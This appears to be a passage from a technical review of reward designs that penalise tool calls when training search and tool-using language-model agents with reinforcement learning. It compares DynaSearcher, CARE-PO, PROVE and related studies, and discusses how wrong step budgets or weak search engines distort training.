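On the first two tests, the model scored lower with a penalty that had no margin than with no penalty at all. This makes sense for tasks where a model has to explore first, such as by listing the files in a folder, but the evidence is thin. When the researchers generated the training data with a different model and kept the reward unchanged, Qwen3-4B scored 22.6% on BFCL Multi-Turn instead of 29.0%. They describe the results of that comparison as within noise. If so, the 6.6-point loss from removing the margin could be noise too. They don't report how many calls any of these models made.

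### DynaSearcher: a charge for searching beyond the annotated steps

Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *DynaSearcher*, give a search model extra reward for recall, the share of the relevant documents that it retrieves. A model could raise its recall simply by searching more, so they subtract a penalty based on the number of reasoning steps that the dataset lists for the question:

extra reward = 0.5 × (recall − penalty)

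penalty = 1 − 0.9^(searches − annotated steps), but never below −0.2

On a two-step question, the penalty is 0.05 for a third search and another 0.045 for a fourth. If the question has two relevant documents, finding one of them adds 0.25 to the reward, so a third search raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-five chance of finding the missing one.

*ASTRA* (2026) shows that a recall reward alone leads to endless searching in another kind of agent. Hao and colleagues don't show this themselves. When ASTRA's reward counted only the share of subtasks solved, the number of tool calls rose sharply until training collapsed. When the reward counted only how many of the calls were useful, the model's interactions became much shorter. Combining the two kept training stable.

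The effect of DynaSearcher's penalty is unknown because Hao and colleagues did not test the recall reward without it or report search counts. Adding the recall reward and the penalty together raised average F1 from 53.9% to 58.9% on the test sets related to the training data, and from 34.3% to 38.8% on the other test sets.

The recall reward may not be necessary. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added 0.1 to the reward for wrong answers when the retrieved text contained the correct one. Average accuracy fell by 4.9 points in one of four comparisons and changed by at most 1.5 points in the others.

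### When the reference is wrong

All three budgets come from a record of how a person or model solved the task. Suppose the reference has four calls, but a careful model needs seven. Compared with a correct answer in four calls, the three extra calls lower the reward by about 0.32 with CARE-PO, 0.14 with DynaSearcher and 0.01 with PROVE. The total rewards are on slightly different scales, but PROVE's margin clearly offsets most of the error in the budget.

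Ye and colleagues argue that a wrong budget changes the strength of the pressure to make fewer calls but not its direction, because fewer calls always score higher when the outcome and the evidence are the same. This helps if the budget is too high, since the model still has a reason to economise. But if the budget is too low, the model continues to be rewarded for saving another call, however few it already makes.

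Errors in the list of required evidence or steps can lead to larger penalties than errors in the number of calls. CARE-PO penalizes a correct answer by half a budget if the source used doesn't mention one of two listed facts. PROVE deducts 0.125 from a valid solution that skips one of four reference steps, which is ten times the penalty for a seventh call.

In DynaSearcher, the annotation counts steps of reasoning, which may differ from the number of searches needed. A single page may answer both halves of a question, or the model may need three queries to find one obscure name. The penalty also becomes a small bonus when the model makes fewer searches than the annotated number of steps. On a two-step question, a model that doesn't search receives a bonus of 0.1, whether or not its answer is right.

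### When the search engine returns poor results

The number of searches a question needs also depends on the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested the same models with an older keyword-based engine and a stronger one. For most of the proprietary models, the stronger engine reduced the number of searches by about one to three and improved accuracy. A budget set using a good engine could therefore be several calls too small for a worse one. Training can amplify the difference. Jin and colleagues found that models trained with the weaker type of engine searched often but inefficiently, while models trained with an engine that returned random text stopped searching.

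PROVE largely avoids this problem because its simulated services return to the same starting state for every attempt, so the reference solution should still work. CARE-PO trains on the live web, where pages change after the original rollout is recorded. It still gives the longer rollout a higher reward if more searching turns a wrong answer into a right one. But when every rollout succeeds, it gives the highest reward to the one that stopped searching first, even if that one relied on a single doubtful page.

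DynaSearcher's bonus for fewer searches can be harmful here. If every answer to a two-step question is equally wrong and the searches found none of the relevant documents, the rollouts that didn't search still get a slightly higher reward. GRPO magnifies that small difference, so the search engine's failure trains the model to search less.

CARE-PO's judge also treats repeated confirmation as waste. In one GAIA task about a clinical trial, the original 27B model made 12 to 16 calls, the low-effort version 3 and the high-effort version 7. All of them answered correctly. The high-effort version's four additional calls checked the trial's identifier and the relevant field of its record. Such checks help when the first page is wrong, but GAIA answers are scored by strict comparison with a reference, so checking itself earns no credit. Across GAIA, the high-effort version solved slightly fewer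 tasks than the low-effort one, so there is no sign that its extra calls made it more accurate.
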